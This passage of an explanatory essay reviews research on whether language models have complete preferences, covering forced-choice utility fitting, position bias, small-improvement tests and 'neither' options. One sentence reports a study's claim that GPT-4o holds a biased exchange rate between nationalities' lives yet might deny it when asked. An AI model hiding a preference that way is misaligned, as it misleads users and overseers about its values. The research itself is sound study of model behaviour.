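Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, as in Benavoli and colleagues' formula. If x's average is 1 higher than the other option's and both variances are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time.

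The separate variances make this model more flexible than Bradley–Terry. It could fit Rosa's choices between her first three replies by giving the blunt reply a variance large enough that it beats either warm one about half the time. But it can't fit her choices among all four. If each corrected reply beats its own uncorrected version 95% of the time, then at least one of them must beat the other uncorrected reply at least 79% of the time, whatever the averages and variances. Rosa chose each corrected reply over the other uncorrected one only half the time.

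Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles. For the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were cycles. Mazeika and colleagues then used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny such a preference if asked directly. They fitted a utility curve for each country and found the numbers of lives at which the curves gave equal utility. This method assumes that an exact rate exists, just as the standard gamble assumed that Martha had an exact indifference point. It would produce a single rate even if GPT-4o had no ranking over a range of trades.

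### Decisiveness and completeness

Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence, meaning how strongly its answers favoured one outcome over the other, as a proxy for completeness. Confidence rose with capability, and they interpreted this as emerging completeness. They acknowledged that the pattern of decisive answers might still be random.

But a model can have either confidence or completeness without the other. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence. A model with no preferences might always choose the outcome whose description came first alphabetically. Its choices would have the highest possible confidence, never form a cycle and fit a utility function perfectly.

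Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use "completeness" in a different sense. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks, and measured completeness as the probability that a model answered with one of the option labels it was given. Ten models scored above 0.96, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.90 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76.

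This score measures whether a model follows the instruction to answer "A" or "B". A model that picked a label at random would score 1, and one that answered "neither" because it couldn't rank the portfolios would score 0. A low score doesn't necessarily mean indecision, since Buchanan and Foster note that some models start their answers with formatting characters.

They also tested continuity by gradually improving one portfolio until it went from worse than a fixed alternative to better than it. Every model switched from choosing the alternative to choosing the portfolio, which Buchanan and Foster count as crossing a point of indifference. But Martha also switches, from refusing a treatment with a 60% chance of success to accepting one with a 99% chance, and she has no point of indifference in between.

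### What "always pick A" could mean

When a model chooses each outcome in a pair 50% of the time, it has often given the same letter every time, whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference in this way.

In their main example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They also found that averaging over the two orders, which counts answering "A" both times as an even split, made the fitted utilities better at predicting new answers.

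This is good evidence that "always A" doesn't express a preference for whichever outcome comes first, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the outcomes. If GPT-4o were unable to rank $3,000 against the car, it could still prefer $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Likewise, Nora could rank law against a very well-paid or badly paid music career, but not against those in between. Averaging would improve the fit for unranked pairs too, because it keeps a habit of choosing the first option from being recorded as a preference.

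Exact indifference is the least likely explanation. Only one sum of money can be exactly as good as the car, and it would be a coincidence if that sum were $3,000. More plausibly, GPT-4o answers "A" for a range of sums, either because it doesn't rank those sums against the car or because its bias towards the first option outweighs small differences in utility. Asking two more questions, each in both orders, would distinguish these explanations.

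| Why the model answers "A" in both orders | $3,010 or the car | $3,010 or $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly indifferent | Takes the money | Takes $3,010 |
| It has no ranking and falls back on "A" | Still answers "A" | Takes $3,010 |
| It has a ranking, but position outweighs small differences | Still answers "A" | Still answers "A" |

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two labels for the same portfolio, so the options were equal. Nine of the models chose the same label almost every time. Equality can therefore produce answers that depend on position, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest, but so could an inability to compare the options.

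### A ranking that predicts every answer

Suppose a model judges 100 outcomes by how much they help people and how much they help animals, and prefers one outcome to another only if it is better in both respects. If the two kinds of benefit are unrelated, the model has no ranking for about half of the 4,950 pairs. Suppose also that when a researcher forces it to choose between two unranked outcomes, it always picks the one that helps people more.

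The model's answers then follow a single ranking by benefit to people. A second model that cared only about people, and so had complete preferences, would give exactly the same answers, so no number of forced choices could distinguish the two. Even the small-improvement test would fail if it used forced answers, because making the rejected outcome slightly better for animals would change neither model's choice.

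If a preference is only a disposition to make forced choices, two models that always choose alike arguably have the same preferences. But the first model might behave differently when it could decline or ask its user, and its habit might not carry over to other situations.

Several studies have therefore measured more than hypothetical answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting words alphabetically or writing metaphors. In the other experiments, they chose between questions to answer or between professional tasks.

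Models were more inclined to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements or recommending products. The favorite of almost all the models was a set of questions that the researchers had written to match what models produce when they can write about anything. The typical gap between the most and least popular kinds of question corresponded to a 97% chance of choosing the more popular one. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

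These results show that models systematically prefer some kinds of task to others, even when they have to do the work, but not that their preferences are complete, because every trial required a choice. Wang and colleagues also found that several models had a strong bias towards the task in one position, and they removed its effect from the scores. This correction was necessary, but it gives two tasks similar scores whether a model finds them equal or can't rank them. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its Claude models, contain similar tests on a narrower range of task features.

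Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a ranking fitted to a model's choices predicts how well the model works. They first asked seven models to choose between policies, or between saving lives of different nationalities, religions or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the answers left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

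The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome was high in the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of language models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

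| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the entry written with it |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" as a description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the panel could tell, so the task was probably sensitive enough to detect a difference. The rankings predicted further answers of the same kind but had no detectable effect on effort.

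This shows that accurate prediction of a model's forced answers is weak evidence about what the model will do elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the rankings were artefacts of the questionnaire, since a conscientious translator can prefer some charities to others and still translate no better when the fee goes to a favourite one.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) reached a similar conclusion about cooperation. They used 15 standard economic tests to estimate how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. These estimates didn't consistently predict how the models played three games in which those aims conflicted. Estimates from one game did help to predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour had some stable structure that the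 tests didn't measure.

### Changing the wording and improving the options

If a model chooses by habit between outcomes it doesn't rank, changing the wording may reveal the habit. A model that chose alphabetically, for instance, would change many of its answers if someone rephrased the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a smaller version the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, under different labels and in the middle of long software records. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these variations, which rules out crude habits like choosing alphabetically.

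However, a high correlation is weaker evidence that answers about close pairs are consistent. Suppose one wording produced a ranking of all 500 outcomes, and another produced the same ranking with the order reversed within every group of ten neighbours. The two rankings would disagree about 2,250 pairs, including most of the closest ones, but their rank correlation would still be 0.999. To find unranked pairs, researchers would have to check whether individual answers stay the same when the question is reworded.

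Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) come closest to a small-improvement test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, making ladders of seven steps. Sixteen model configurations compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, in both orders. A model should choose a higher step over an unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses a lower one. For example, a model that chooses saving four species over a new national park shouldn't choose the park over saving five.

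On average, the models met this condition on all seven steps in only 59.5% of cases. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, met it in 80.1%. Reasoning, which lets a model work through a question before answering, raised the score of each of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. Size mattered less, since the medium-sized GPT-5.4 model beat the largest. Despite the frequent reversals, a simple statistical model could again predict the answers fairly well from the step and the unrelated outcome.

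Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. But the models' choices could also reflect incomplete preferences. If a model can't rank saving species against a new park, it can choose the park even after the species option improves without contradicting any of its preferences. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time. We would expect this pattern from someone like Nora, who can always rank two law careers but can't always rank law against music.

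The contrast arises partly because a single reversal anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of a reversal, about 40% of cases would fail. An 8% rate is still well above the 2.7% error rate within ladders, so comparisons between different kinds of outcome do seem harder for the models.

The reversals were most common for outcomes about personal freedom and religion, and least common for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the texts they learned from. Values also often conflict on freedom and religion, but a model with no gaps in its own preferences could still give inconsistent answers by switching between several people's complete rankings.

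The test can also miss gaps. A model that answered "A" to every comparison between a ladder and an unrelated outcome would choose each of the seven steps exactly half the time. It would pass because its results never fell from one step to the next, even though it responded to none of the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its answers showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of cases, so at least 22% of its cases passed without one. Many of these could be clear preferences that no step was large enough to reverse, but an even split on every step would suggest a gap.

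### Giving models a way to decline

A "neither" option could distinguish between the two models that always picked the outcome that was better for people, if they answered honestly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral.

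A model that answers "depends" may still be able to compare the two values. For example, it might clearly prefer truthfulness in a courtroom and privacy in a hospital. But many models also often gave neutral answers when Mahajan and colleagues described specific dilemmas, so missing context can't be the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained models not to take sides on moral questions.

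The researchers ranked the values without the neutral answers, then compared this ranking with one based on forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when both sets of answers were forced and about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions. Letting models abstain therefore seems to filter out comparisons on which they had weak or no preferences. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to support a ranking. Even the ranking with the higher correlation orders pairs of values on which the model gave a neutral answer.

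*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a much smaller effect in tests of social bias. Adding a "Prefer not to answer" option rarely changed a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. Models did use the option, but their remaining answers split in much the same way as their forced answers.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a model chooses one group over another in 60 out of 100 forced answers. If it can decline, it might skip half of the questions and choose the same group in 30 of the other 50, which is still 60%. A stable average therefore shows that forcing an answer may have little effect on an overall estimate of bias, but not that the model has a ranking for every pair. The option to decline always came last, so models with a position bias may have used it more or less than they otherwise would.

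Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models questions about kidney patients from the earlier human surveys. The models rarely selected the coin-toss option when it was available, unlike the people in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment. When a patient had to be picked, the models' answers also varied less, with the less popular patient chosen between 0.2% and 6% of the time, compared with 17% for people.

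That last comparison exaggerates the difference, since repeated answers from one model resemble one person's answers more than a crowd's. The shortage of coin tosses is harder to dismiss, but it could come from training rather than from complete preferences. Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, although the models still didn't match the human pattern of uncertainty. If so little training can change how often a model reports indecision, those reports don't reliably show whether it has a ranking.

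If a model could decline both of two tasks, rather than both of two answers on a questionnaire, its choice would have a practical consequence. This option would be most informative for harmless tasks, because a model might refuse to write either a computer virus or a threatening letter even if it clearly ranked one as worse. Refusing both would then show only that neither was acceptable. Researchers could also use the small-improvement test to check whether a model that declined was merely indifferent.

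### Whether models recognise an open question

A model that acts for someone also has to recognise when that person's stated preferences don't settle a choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B, on this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. Their test questions have correct answers because they concern what follows from a ranking given in the prompt.

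Suppose a shopper ranks apples first, bananas second, cherries third and dates fourth. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer a basket with an apple and a date or one with a banana and some cherries. The first basket has both her favorite and her least favorite fruit, so she might value either basket more.

All four models answered almost every question of this kind by choosing the basket with the highest-ranked item. This is the lexical rule Frank applied to survival and pain, but nobody had told the models that the shopper followed it. They kept to the rule even when the basket they chose held one item and the other held 20. Only a few of their answers identified the rule as an assumption.

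The models made different mistakes when working out a partial order from a list of comparisons. The list ranks two items only if a chain of comparisons links them. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when there was no chain, sometimes by counting how many items each option beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call a pair incomparable when a chain did exist. Their high scores on the open questions, where there is no chain, therefore came partly from a tendency to answer "incomparable" even when it was wrong.

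Hosseini and colleagues found that changing the question's format helped with some tasks. They either added the words "if known" or offered "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several answers. The second change had the larger effect, but on partial orders the results varied by model. Gemini became better at recognising questions that the list left open, while Claude began to choose the new answer even when the list gave enough information to decide. Researchers who offer a model a "cannot compare" option therefore need to check how it uses that option both on pairs it should be able to rank and on pairs it shouldn't.

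Neither telling the models not to make assumptions nor showing them worked examples reliably solved the problem. Letting them write and run programs removed the errors caused by long lists but didn't help with the questions about baskets. The models wrote the lexical rule into their programs, and every answer to the open questions about baskets was wrong.
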